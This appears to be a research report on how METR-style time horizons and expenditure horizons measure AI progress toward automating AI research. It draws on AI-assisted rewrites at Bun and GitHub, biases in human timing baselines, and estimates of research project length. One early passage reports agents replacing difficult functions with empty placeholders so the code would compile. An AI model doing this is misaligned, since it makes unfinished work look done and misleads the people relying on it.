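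Measured in person-hours, the rewrite was about 60 times as long as a one-month threshold. But the model did not necessarily have a horizon of 10,000 hours, or even of a month. Sumner divided the work into small pieces and changed the instructions when agents went wrong, such as when they started replacing difficult functions with empty placeholders so that the code would compile. Bun also already had a test suite of about a million checks that worked with either language. METR could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours at the time, so the model's horizon is unknown, but no single agent seems to have needed a horizon of months. When people can divide and check work this easily, it would be unsafe to give a model the all-clear because its horizon is shorter than a project's total person-hours.

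### GitHub: large savings in labour, smaller ones in time

The second rewrite was of the software that runs GitHub's Copilot coding agent. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, says the new version has 800,000 lines of Rust. The work took about 14.5 weeks. Downie (2026), in *Making the migration affordable*, quotes Toub's estimate that the project would previously have taken a whole team "a year or two".

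GitHub promoted its Rust rewrite of the Copilot runtime as the work of one engineer and a team of agents. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, considers this true only in a narrow sense. The engineer, Toub, drove the project, but teammates reviewed the work and built the connections that let other programs use the new software.

The comparison below assumes five people for Bun and six for GitHub, and leaves out the hours of Toub's teammates because nobody has published them. The program sizes are not directly comparable because Bun's is for the old program and GitHub's is for the new one.

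| | Bun | GitHub's Copilot agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size | 535,496 lines before the rewrite | Over 800,000 lines after it |
| Estimate without AI | A small team for a year | A whole team for one or two years |
| Calendar time with AI | 11 days | 14.5 weeks |
| Reduction in calendar time | About 33 times | About 4 to 7 times |
| Reduction in human hours | More than 50 times | About 20 to 40 times |
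| Cost of AI use | $165,000 | $120,000 |

GitHub's project easily passed METR's danger threshold for research, a tenfold speed-up, when measured in human hours, but fell short of it in calendar time. The same gap could occur in AI research, where experiments take time to run.

Strategy probably explains part of the difference between the two projects. Sumner replaced everything at once because a gradual rewrite would have required temporary code. GitHub replaced its software piece by piece in 128 merges, and InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the company kept releasing new versions throughout. This was slower, but the rest of the team could continue other work.

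Both rewrites were unusually favourable to AI, because the old program defined the correct behaviour and existing tests could check the new one. Both companies also sell the AI tools they used, so they had a reason to publicise a success. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) lists other recent rewrites at Shopify, X and Discord, so large rewrites have become more common. However, such a list would probably miss projects that companies quietly abandoned.

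### Whether copies of an AI escape Brooks's law

Copies of an AI should avoid some of the extra work that Brooks described. A new copy needs no recruiting, has the same skills as the others, and can read long instructions in seconds. Sumner's agents wrote down the rules for translating Zig into Rust, along with a table of how long each piece of data should stay in memory, and every later copy could use both. At GitHub, Toub split one part of the rewrite among 15 agent sessions, each with its own branch (a separate line of changes to the code).

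OpenAI's *Harness engineering* also describes three engineers directing agents that produced about a million lines of code in five months. The team merged around 1,500 sets of changes, an average of 3.5 per engineer per day, and the company was surprised that the rate increased over time. This is fairly weak evidence about coordination, since the changes vary in size and the agents may simply have improved.

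The Bun rewrite also shows that copies of an AI can interfere with each other's work. About two minutes after Sumner started the full translation, one agent set aside unfinished changes in the shared files, another restored them, and a third discarded everything. Sumner could not give each agent its own copy of the program, because the disk was too small and the agents would eventually have to compile the pieces together. Sumner banned the commands that caused this, along with any slow ones, and divided the agents among four copies of the program.

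When the 64 copies were fixing compiler errors, only 16 of them wrote original fixes. The copies worked in groups of four, in which one wrote a fix, two looked for faults in it, and one applied the corrections. A human team would also need reviewers, but probably not two for every programmer.

AI agents therefore seem to need less training and conversation, but they still have to merge and check their work and share equipment. It is unclear how this overhead grows with the number of copies, because neither Sumner nor GitHub repeated the same work with more or fewer agents. Rewrites are also easy to divide by file. A research project in which every result changes the plan would probably gain much less from 64 copies.

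### Measuring in money instead of hours

Counting hours also leaves out other costs, such as computing power for experiments. In July 2026 METR proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon, which includes these costs. It is the budget at which an AI agent and a human would achieve the same improvement on a problem. Below that budget the agent is better value, and above it the human is.

METR tried the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

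To estimate the cost of human labour, METR interviewed two leading contestants about six of their records. They had spent about 142 hours on improvements totalling 9.8%, or roughly 14 hours for each 1%. METR also asked a language model to estimate the effort behind each record, and scaled its estimates up by 58% because they were too low for the six records with human estimates. METR settled on about 16 hours per 1% speed-up. At $150 an hour this is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

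The contest illustrates the four quantities. METR puts the total effort at about 1,650 person-hours, worth $250,000, spread over almost two years of calendar time. The 38 contributors averaged about 43 hours each, although the top ten produced 90% of the speed-up. Each record built on the one before, but nobody has estimated the longest serial chain. The total is probably too low, because METR left out about 500 hours that one of the two contestants reported spending over a year on thinking and talking about ideas. Including those hours would raise the total by 30%.

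METR gave AI agents the 78th record, from March 2026, and let each spend up to $10,000 over five days. Each agent had 32 H100 chips for its experiments, which made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR then repeated the measurements to remove lucky results. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had made no real progress, so their expenditure horizons were zero. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest, and the final version it produced was about 1.5% faster than the starting point.

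At $150 an hour, $3,300 would buy 22 hours of human work. METR warns that this conversion is awkward when most of the money goes on experiments. The contest's maintainer thought only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up came from changes worth adopting.

The results depend heavily on the assumed cost of human progress:

| Human cost of a 1% speed-up | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
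| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the human cost changes Opus 4.8's horizon by a factor of 120, so the measure is better for comparing models than for setting a danger level. The results also go out of date quickly. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* notes that METR did not test newer models such as Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5. METR tested only agents working alone, so the figures do not show how much people and agents could achieve together.

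Unlike counting hours, measuring spending accounts for the number of copies, because running 64 copies costs more than running one. METR's explanation for the low horizons, that an agent may be able to find only certain kinds of improvement, also suggests why extra copies may add little. Once one run has found those improvements, a second will mostly search the same ground, even if the copies coordinate perfectly. But an expenditure horizon does not measure calendar time. An agent that finds an improvement in an hour gets the same score as one that takes a week at the same cost, although the faster agent could matter far more in a race to improve AI. METR suggests that evaluators could measure a separate horizon for calendar time.

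The expenditure horizon exists only if agents eventually become worse value than people as the budget grows. METR thinks this still holds but expects that to change at some point. Once an agent is better value at every budget, the two curves never cross and the horizon is undefined. On NanoGPT alone, this would show only that agents had overtaken people at one narrow problem. If it happened across all of frontier AI research, METR writes, AI research would count as automated by many definitions, including those in many developers' safety policies. That point doesn't correspond to a particular dollar figure, and the horizon could rise very steeply just before it, since a small improvement in what agents achieve at high budgets can move the crossing a long way. METR proposes that once the horizon is undefined, evaluators measure agents as it measured the contestants, by how much they spend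 for each further 1% improvement.

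## Whose hours count: skill, familiarity, tools and failed attempts

Even when one person does a task alone, the time it takes depends on who does it. In 2025 a METR script crashed while saving a chart. Someone who maintained the code fixed it in five minutes, while a skilled contractor who had never seen the code took 81 minutes.

The choice of workers affects a duration threshold in two places. METR labels its test tasks with one group's times, while the duration D of a reference activity usually comes from another group, such as a company's own staff. If the two groups differ in skill, knowledge of the project or tools, a horizon of D hours and a project of D hours may represent quite different amounts of work.

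### Skill

The people METR timed were strong but not exceptional. Kwa and colleagues report that most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities, and that METR paid bonuses for finishing a task and for beating other people's times. Kwa and colleagues think they were probably much more skilled than the average software engineer. But one of the paper's main authors says in METR's later list of clarifications that top engineers, such as employees of leading AI companies, would be faster still.

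METR gives no figure for how much faster, but the spread among its own workers gives some idea. METR's analysis treats the human time for each task as exactly known. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) dropped that assumption and carried the uncertainty through to the horizons. Random errors in the human times made the horizons' confidence intervals 14% wider. A systematic error as large as the spread between people moved the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

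Completion times are roughly log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. If the factor of 2.3 is one standard deviation and a project takes a typical worker 167 hours, about one worker in six would finish in under 73 hours and another one in six would need more than 384. About one in 40 would finish in under 32 hours. These figures probably exaggerate the differences in skill, because the spread also includes luck and how well each task suited the person. Luck should partly even out over a month. Still, a project that takes a leading AI company's best engineer a month could easily take METR's contractors two.

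Skill affects METR's eight-hour machine learning tasks differently. METR gave people a fixed eight hours to score as highly as they could, then set the pass mark at the average score of those who had worked for seven to nine hours. More skilled people would have raised the pass mark, but the tasks would still have been labelled as eight hours long. An AI system would then have failed them more often, and its measured time horizon would have been shorter.

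### Familiarity

METR tested how familiarity with a project affects the time a fix takes, using real problems from one of its internal code repositories. The maintainers, who look after the code, recorded how long each fix took them. METR then had outside contractors attempt some of the same fixes, and maintainers graded the results as they would a colleague's work. Kwa and colleagues report that the contractors took 5 to 18 times longer, but this range comes from only four comparisons.

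| Problem | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Extra time | Grade of contractor's fix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Issue 1 | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 16 | 76 minutes | Usable as it was |
| Issue 8 | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 5.7 | 93 minutes | Needed changes before use |
| Issue 9, second part | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 14 | 64 minutes | Usable as it was |
| Issue 11 | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 19 | 88 minutes | Usable, with small flaws |

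The contractor on issue 9 worked on a slightly different version of the problem. The contractor on issue 8 took almost six times as long as the maintainer and still didn't produce a usable fix. The one-sentence description of that issue was that METR's resampling code did not reweight runs. A maintainer would know at once what this meant and where to look.

Three of the four fixes took the maintainer only five minutes, so the ratios are weak evidence about longer work. The contractors' extra time varied much less than the ratios, from 64 to 93 minutes. Perhaps they needed an hour or more to learn the code, however small the fix.

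The two readings give very different answers for longer tasks. The longest problem in METR's set took a maintainer 235 minutes, and METR has no contractor time for it. If newcomers need about 80 extra minutes, a contractor would have finished in a little over five hours. If they take about 12 times as long (the geometric mean of the four ratios), the fix would have taken 47 hours. Four comparisons are too few to settle which reading is right, and newcomers also have more to learn on a larger project. If onboarding took three weeks, a month-long project that takes an insider 167 hours would take a newcomer about 287, or 1.7 times as long. That seems much more plausible than a factor of 18.

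METR also ran AI agents on these problems, and they did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times did. OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes, so five-minute tasks should have been easy for it. On two of the five-minute fixes its average grades were 0.88 and 0.85 out of 1, but on issue 11, which took the contractor 93 minutes, it scored zero in all eight attempts. These results are the main evidence for METR's advice to read its task lengths as the time a new hire or freelancer would need. The evidence is limited and comes from models that are now two years old. A newer agent that can read a whole code repository in minutes may need less time to become familiar with the code.

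Usually only insiders can say how long a reference activity took. If a research team reports that a project took 500 hours, a low-context worker would probably need longer. METR's horizons are in low-context hours, so a 500-hour threshold would be too low to serve as an alarm, though it would give an all-clear some extra margin.

### Tools

METR's rules on AI tools varied by task when it timed human workers. For most of the longer tasks, it discarded attempts by people who had used forbidden AI tools. It allowed AI on the eight-hour machine learning tasks, which may have raised the pass marks.

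AI tools may not have mattered much at first. In early 2025, METR (2025) ran a randomised trial with experienced open-source developers working on their own projects. The developers took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI tools, although they believed the tools were making them faster.

By late 2026, the choice of tools made a large difference to how long a task took. In METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud asked every participant to make the same model fine-tuning script run faster. They randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and allowed eight hours of active human time. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

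The same result therefore took a person either eight hours or 4.4 hours, depending on which AI model they used. Everyone in the pilot had AI help, so it does not show how long an unaided person would have needed. It also covers only one task, which suits AI because anyone can check a script's speed by running it. The gap between the two models might be smaller on work that is harder to check.

A threshold based on recent projects has the same problem. Suppose a team using Fable 5 logs 167 hours on a project in late 2026. If the pilot's ratio applied to the whole project, the team would have needed about 300 hours with Opus 4.6. Most of METR's timed workers had no AI help. An evaluator who takes D from the new timesheet and compares it with METR's horizons would therefore set the threshold too low, and the error would grow with each generation of models.

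It is becoming difficult to remedy this by continuing to time people who work without AI. When METR (2026) ran a second trial, developers increasingly held back work that they expected AI to speed up, because the study might have required them to do it by hand. METR thinks it was probably missing data on the most active users of AI. Lower pay, at $50 an hour instead of $150, probably made this worse. Some developers also said that they chose different kinds of task when they could use AI agents. In a progress report, METR (2026) adds that many developers now run agents on several tasks at once. If a person supervises three tasks for six hours, it is unclear whether to count six hours or two for each task.

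### Failed attempts

Many of METR's timed workers did not finish their tasks. Kwa and colleagues report 286 successes on tasks longer than a minute, but give the number of attempts as 558 in one part of the paper and 454 in another. The success rate was between 51% and 63% overall, and often below half on the longer tasks.

METR averages only the times of successful attempts, which makes tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose four people would need 3, 6, 12 and 24 hours to finish a task, but anyone who hasn't finished after eight hours gives up. Only the first two finish, and the geometric mean of their times is 4.2 hours. The geometric mean of all four times would be 8.5 hours, twice as long. The bias is worst on long tasks because more people give up on them.

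METR left the failures out because some people lacked the right expertise and others stopped for unclear reasons, perhaps interruption or boredom. The pay scheme also encouraged people to guess quickly or give up early and move on to a task where they expected to earn more. Such failures are weak evidence of how hard a task would be for an AI, so counting every one as proof of a long task would overcorrect.

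Survival analysis, a method from medical statistics, treats a failed attempt of five hours as evidence that the task takes that person more than five hours, without guessing how much more. METR acknowledges in its clarifications that this would lengthen the estimated task times. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, taking failures into account raised the AI systems' horizons by 28% to 47%, even though they had succeeded at the same tasks as before. If the same correction applied to a measured horizon of 40 hours, it would become 51 to 59 hours.

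Kwa and colleagues also scored the timed workers as if they were AI agents. The workers' 50% horizon was around 1.5 hours, even though METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues think the pay scheme made this figure artificially low, and they are probably right. But the result still shows that a system with a 10-hour horizon does more than match what a typical contractor achieves in 10 hours, since contractors often failed at tasks of that length.

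The type of average matters less. For two workers who need two hours and eight, the ordinary arithmetic mean is five hours instead of four. That 25% difference happens to match METR's estimate of how much longer its tasks would be on average if it switched to the arithmetic mean. For log-normal times the ratio between the two is

$$\frac{\text{arithmetic mean}}{\text{geometric mean}} = e^{\sigma^2/2}$$

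where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the times. A spread of a factor of 2.3 gives a ratio of about 1.4. The ratio in METR's data would be smaller because a few attempts rarely include the slowest people.

METR prefers the geometric mean because it predicts AI success better. Someone budgeting for a project would want the arithmetic mean, since a few very slow workers can account for much of the cost. If D comes from a budget and the horizon from METR, the two figures are based on different averages.

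### Why long tasks have the worst measurements

Thresholds of a week or a month depend on the longest tasks, which have the fewest human timings. In the 2025 paper, METR had to estimate the length of 21 of its 169 tasks from practice runs and the lengths of similar tasks. It relied even more on estimates in its later suites, especially for tasks of eight hours or more.

The main reason is cost. Two timed attempts at each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours, more than the 2,529 hours of human work behind the whole 2025 paper, and cost $480,000 at $150 an hour. If half the attempts failed after running the full length, getting two successes per task would double both the hours and the cost. Two attempts at each of fifty month-long tasks would take at least 16,700 hours, or more than eight years of one person's full-time work, and cost about $2.5 million.

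Long tasks are also harder to score. Kwa and colleagues note that the success criteria for realistic, difficult tasks are often too complex for a program to check, so a person has to grade each attempt. METR's November 2026 suite includes more open-ended tasks than before, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). An open-ended task has no natural end, so the time a person needs also depends on how good the result has to be.

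Because there are so few long tasks, small changes in the analysis can have large effects. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the success curves (METR, 2026). The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones.

### How far experts misjudge software effort

Research on software projects suggests that experts' estimates are a poor substitute for timings. In 2003, Kjetil Moløkken and Magne Jørgensen reviewed surveys of software projects and found that projects took on average 30% to 40% more effort than planned. Experts are also inconsistent. In a 2007 study by Stein Grimstad and Magne Jørgensen, seven experienced professionals estimated 60 software tasks over three months, without being told that six of the tasks came up twice. When the same person estimated the same task twice, the two figures differed by 71% on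 average.

Even people who have just done the work can misjudge how long it took. After METR's 2025 trial, the developers thought AI had cut their time by about 20%, but it had added 19%. Relative to working without AI, tasks with AI therefore took about one and a half times as long as the developers believed.

A shared bias in the estimates is a more serious problem than inconsistency, because it doesn't cancel out over many tasks as random errors partly do. If the people who estimate METR's long tasks are as optimistic as the average project planner, those tasks take about a third longer than estimated, and AI systems that complete them have longer horizons than METR reports. But METR's estimators may be less optimistic than planners, because they aren't trying to win a contract or please a manager. They could also overestimate, for example by basing an estimate on a practice run by someone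 who struggled.

Biased estimates of task length can distort the measured rate of AI progress. The task lengths in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, are annotators' guesses, and Kwa and colleagues found that the annotators had underestimated the easiest problems the most. This made weak models look weaker than they were, so later models seemed to have improved faster. The horizon on SWE-bench Verified doubled about every 70 days, compared with 104 days on METR's own tasks over the same period. Kwa and colleagues attribute the difference to the annotators' guesses.

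Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR's benchmark is not good enough to justify the importance people give it. A common defence is that other benchmarks show similar growth. One reply, in a follow-up comment at Transformer, which published the article, is that many of the time horizons from those benchmarks also depend on annotators' guesses, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. The SWE-bench result supports this reply, since the guesses seem to have distorted its growth rate as well as its level.

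### Whether consistency is enough

A more basic objection is that completion time mixes the difficulty of a task with the ability of the person doing it. If $t_{ij}$ is the time that person $j$ needs for task $i$, a simple model is

$$\log t_{ij} = d_i - a_j + e_{ij}$$

where $d_i$ is the task's difficulty, $a_j$ is the person's ability, and $e_{ij}$ is luck. Averaging over the few people who attempted a task gives its difficulty minus their average ability. A 10-hour label could mean a hard task that strong people did or an easier one that weak people did, and the label alone cannot distinguish them.

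METR replies that there were several reasonable ways to set human times, and that consistency mattered most. The success curve supports this up to a point, because human time enters it only through the ratio of task length to horizon, $t/h$. If METR had used workers who were twice as fast on every task, every $t$ and every $h$ would halve, but the doubling time would stay the same. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation.

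Evidence also suggests that the labels mostly reflect difficulty. Kwa and colleagues found a correlation of 0.91 between the logarithm of human time and the average success rate of AI models, which could not happen if the labels depended mainly on who had attempted each task. But the correlation would be just as high if every label were too long or too short by the same factor.

The error is not consistent if it grows with the length of the task. METR tried to match people to suitable tasks, so more skilled people may have done the harder ones, which would make long tasks look too short. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR and warns that it could change the doubling time. If the recorded time is $c\,t^{\gamma}$, where $t$ is the time that equally able workers would have needed, then a corrected horizon of $h$ is recorded as $c\,h^{\gamma}$, and the corrected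 doubling time is $\gamma$ times the recorded one.

METR argues that this kind of error would hardly matter over the full trend, because its tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length. If the recorded times were right for the shortest tasks and half the true value for the longest, $\gamma$ would be about 0.92, and the corrected doubling time would be only 8% shorter. But the error matters more for recent models, which are improving over a much narrower range. If a one-hour label is right and a 32-hour label should be 64 hours, $\gamma$ is 0.83 over that range, and the true doubling time is three months when the recorded one is 3.6. In its clarifications, METR mentions a similar worry from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that errors in the long tasks could have led it to misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025.

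Some forecasts depend less on the exact level. In the forum discussion *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, one participant concedes that horizon estimates are quite sensitive to the human timings. But when that participant compared AI with stronger human workers, their estimate of when AI would reach human level moved only from early to late 2026.

METR's reply is therefore fairly good for a growth rate, METR's main target, but weaker for a threshold, which compares a horizon with a fixed number of hours. The error cancels in that comparison only if the same kind of worker supplied both figures. If METR's contractors take twice as long as a company's staff, they would need about 1,000 hours for a project that the staff finished in 500. An evaluator would have to time contractors on the reference activity, or at least convert the staff's hours to contractor hours, before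 comparing D with a horizon.

Nguyen and Fithian plot AI progress without using human completion times. Their statistical model gives each AI system a score called its Rasch ability. After rescaling, these scores follow METR's published trend almost exactly, and more closely than their model's own time horizons do. This makes it less likely that the rapid growth in METR's chart is an artefact of the human timings. But the scores have no natural unit, so converting one into hours to compare it with a month of work would still require knowing how long the tasks take people.

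## How long a machine learning research project takes

Arguments for a duration threshold on AI research automation often use a machine learning research project as the reference activity. In an end-to-end project, a researcher chooses a question, plans experiments, builds the software for them, runs them, interprets the results and writes everything up. The middle steps usually repeat, because a surprising result often requires a new plan.

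No published study seems to have timed a whole project. NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, asks authors how much computing power their experiments used, but not how many hours they worked. The available evidence is a handful of timings for parts of projects and some researchers' memories of their own work.

| Work | Human time | Kind of evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One machine learning task in METR's suite | 8 hours | Timed, with the limit fixed in advance |
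| One record in the NanoGPT speedrun | About 24 hours | Two contestants' recollections of six records |
| Meeting 41% of the requirements for replicating a paper | 48 hours | Timed |
| Trying variants of one model component | At least a month | One researcher's recollection |

The timed work stops at 48 hours, so any figure for a full project is at least partly a guess.

### Where a researcher's time goes

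*Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) describes how researchers divide their time. Owen, of the research group Epoch AI, interviewed eight researchers from companies, nonprofits and universities. Six stressed planning and forming hypotheses, but their descriptions suggested that these take little of a project's time. Writing and debugging code matters about as much and takes much longer. It remained a core part of everyone's work, even for those who did more planning as they became more senior.

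Owen gives no hours for any stage, and found it unclear how to measure the time spent on planning, because researchers also form ideas while they read papers or design experiments. The NanoGPT speedrun suggests that this background thinking can take a long time. One contestant spent 500 hours thinking and talking about ideas, more than three times what both contestants together spent on their six records, although some of the thinking probably served other work too. So planning may be quick only if this background thinking isn't counted.

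The share of time spent on engineering also varies between projects. Owen showed the researchers two test tasks. One was to replace a model's attention mechanism, which relates each word to the others, with a "sparse" version that skips most of the comparisons, then retrain and test the model. The other was to find a timing fault in code for Nvidia chips. One researcher, who had spent at least a month on variants of sparse attention, said an AI that could do the first task would automate 60% of their time. Another thought such an AI would save hours or days in a multi-month project.

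Even at the 60% figure, a researcher would be at most 2.5 times faster, since 40% of the work would remain. Six of the eight doubted that AI would manage such tasks in the near future, and one called a productivity gain of 20% to 50% over five years an extremely optimistic upper bound. Two years later, that bound looks far too low. According to Cotra, Anthropic's staff informally report that internal models make them about 12 times more productive. METR's 2025 trial showed that such self-reports are unreliable, but an error as large as the one in that trial would still leave about an eightfold speed-up.

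### Timed pieces of research

The most careful timings cover research engineering, where someone else has already chosen the goal. *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced seven tasks of this kind. One is to make a model fine-tuning script run faster, and another is to use small training experiments to predict the best settings for a much larger run. Sixty-one experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. METR later included these tasks in the suite it uses to measure time horizons.

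An attempt scores 0 if it doesn't improve on the starting solution and 1 if it matches a strong reference solution. Wijk and colleagues found that 82% of the experts' eight-hour attempts scored above 0, but only 24% reached 1, so eight hours was too short for most experts to finish the job to a high standard.

The comparison with AI agents depended on how much time both sides had:

| Total time per environment | Result in 2024 |
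| --- | --- |
| 2 hours | The best agents scored about four times as high as the experts |
| 8 hours | The experts were slightly ahead |
| 32 hours | The experts scored about twice as high as the best agent |

For the last row, Wijk and colleagues took the best of several separate eight-hour attempts by people and the best of many shorter runs by agents. No expert worked on an environment for 32 hours. The result shows that people gained more from extra attempts than agents did. It is weak evidence of what one person could do with a full week, and even weaker evidence of what they could do with a month.

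The agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, so their scores are now out of date. On the illustrative success curve with a slope of 0.8, a system with a 40-hour horizon would succeed at about 78% of eight-hour tasks. METR's November 2026 pilot on a similar script did not include people working without AI. An unaided expert is no longer a very useful comparison for this kind of task.

Replicating a paper covers more of a research project. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) asked AI agents to replicate 20 papers from a leading 2024 conference without using the original code. A rubric split the papers into 8,316 requirements. The best agent, which again used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored an average of 21%.

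Starace and colleagues also recruited people who had, or were studying for, a machine learning PhD. On a subset of three papers, the best of three human attempts met 41% of the requirements after 48 hours of work. OpenAI's o1 scored 27% on the same papers. It was ahead at first but soon stopped improving, and the humans overtook it after about 24 hours of work. These agent scores are also out of date, as Greenblatt's 2026 experiment with a difficult research task shows.

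If the PhDs had continued at the same rate, a complete replication would have taken about 116 hours. The true figure is probably higher, because the remaining requirements may well have been harder and because 41% was the best of three attempts. Some replications never succeed. In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) tried to reproduce 255 papers without the authors' code and succeeded with 162.

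People replicating a paper know the question, the method and roughly what the results should be. The original researchers had to find all of this out, and probably built several things that didn't work, but they could often start from code they already had. So 116 hours is a reasonable estimate of the time it takes to build and run the experiments in a good conference paper, but not a strict minimum.

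### Short stages that decide the result

A threshold set in total hours weights each stage by its length. Suppose a project takes 400 hours, of which 40 go to choosing a question and planning, 40 to interpreting results, and 320 to everything else. A system that could do only the 320 hours of other work would cover 80% of the total. Working alone, it would still fail at nearly every project, because it would test poor ideas and misread the results.

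This matters because results METR published in November 2026 suggest that 40 hours of planning is harder for an AI than 40 hours of programming. Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that depend on judgement to the usual programming work. In one, AI models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

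If an experienced researcher needs eight hours to sketch a useful evaluation, the success curve for a system with a 40-hour horizon predicts 78% success, but the observed rate was zero. The eight-hour estimate could be wrong, but even for a 40-hour task the curve predicts 50%. Judgement tasks seem to be much harder for AI than their length suggests.

Two things limit what this result shows. METR's researchers design evaluations for a living and may reject most human ideas too, so the zero would be more informative alongside a score for human designs. Models are also improving. Newsroom America reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, though clearing that bar evidently doesn't make a design useful. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify work to remain difficult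 to establish, so nobody can say when models will catch up at these stages.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can recognise a good research idea by comparing their choices with experienced researchers' preferences on 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety experiments. Another human researcher would agree with the recorded preference an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With so few pairs, its true rate could plausibly be between about 50% and 70%.

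The difference between 77% and 60% accuracy matters more when someone has to choose from many ideas, because the errors build up. Suppose a laboratory chooses among 16 proposals with a knockout tournament of pairwise comparisons. The best proposal has to win four rounds. If errors are independent, it wins all four 35% of the time with a judge who is right 77% of the time, and 13% of the time with one who is right 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues note that a poor initial direction can waste substantial time or resources. In a project of several hundred hours, nearly all the hours come after the choice.

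Claude Opus 4.6 generated the proposals in TASTE, so the test doesn't show how well models would judge people's ideas. Baig and colleagues also kept only the preferences that researchers felt strongly confident about, which leaves out the closest calls.

Measuring a research project in hours probably makes it look easier than it is for an AI working alone. That difficulty is less reassuring when people can help, because they could keep doing the planning and interpretation, which are short, and hand over the rest. In the 400-hour example, people would work 80 hours, which allows a speed-up of up to five times. If the two stages took 40 hours in total, the limit would be ten times, which is about the threshold in METR's threat model. Owen's finding that planning takes little time therefore makes a large speed-up from partial automation easier to believe.

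The division of labour would be less clean in practice. Owen's interviewees pointed out that a researcher may need to know the details of an implementation to understand its results. One asked what to conclude if an agent reports that a new design has failed, since the design might be bad or the agent might have made a mistake. Another said the hardest faults to find are in code that runs normally but gives mathematically wrong answers. If people have to check for such faults, interpreting results will take longer when an AI has written the code.

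### Waiting for experiments

A researcher might start a week-long training run and spend the week on something else, so the run adds seven days of calendar time but only one or two person-hours. Two projects could therefore each take 400 person-hours, with one finished in three months and the other in a year.

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) looked at how much this would limit an automated laboratory. In March 2024, interviewers asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine that each employee had 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person (900 times as much thinking), while the computing power for experiments grew at its usual rate. Each researcher considered how this would have changed a real project of theirs that had lasted at least a month.

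Most of the researchers named the running time of experiments as the main constraint. One said their company already had a backlog of experiments waiting for computing power. The researchers guessed that overall AI progress might be two to 20 times faster, and stressed how uncertain they were.

A simple formula shows why 900 times as much thinking could have such a modest effect. If a fraction $w$ of a project's calendar time is unavoidable waiting, and everything else becomes $s$ times faster, then

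$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{w + (1-w)/s}$$

If a 13-week project includes four weeks of waiting, making the other nine weeks ten times faster reduces the total to 4.9 weeks, a speed-up of about 2.7 times. Even if those nine weeks took no time, the speed-up would be only 3.25 times. If waiting were the only limit and everything else went 30 times faster, the researchers' range of two to 20 times would correspond to waiting for between 48% and 2% of the original calendar time. They also considered other limits and ways round them, so these percentages only show how widely they disagreed.

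The amount of waiting can vary, because better researchers can learn more from the same computing power. According to Forethought's interviewees, the main limit on small experiments is usually the time needed to code them, so faster programming would allow many more. AI could also watch every run and stop the unpromising ones early. But small experiments sometimes give misleading results. One researcher gave the example of training a model on human ratings of its answers, which works for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2.

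The interviewees disagreed most about choosing experiments. One thought many people are already good at it, and that noise in the results limits how much better anyone could get. Another thought a few experiments provide most of the value, so an AI that found more of those could achieve a lot with the same chips. If the second view is right, the short planning stage also affects how much of the time spent waiting for experiments is worthwhile.

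These are five people's guesses about a hypothetical scenario. Forethought found the five through its authors' professional networks and considers them most representative of researchers who expect fairly fast progress.

### A range for small and large projects

The table gives rough active hours for a small project, in which one or two people with modest computing power produce a conference paper. The hours are for people who know the field and have little help from AI.

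| Stage | Active hours | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing a question and planning | 20 to 100 | Guess, kept low because of Owen's interviews |
| Building and debugging | 80 to 400 | Guess, anchored to timed replications |
| Running and watching experiments | 20 to 150 | Guess |
| Interpreting results | 20 to 100 | Guess |
| Writing up | 40 to 150 | Guess |
| Whole project | 180 to 900 | Sum of the stages |

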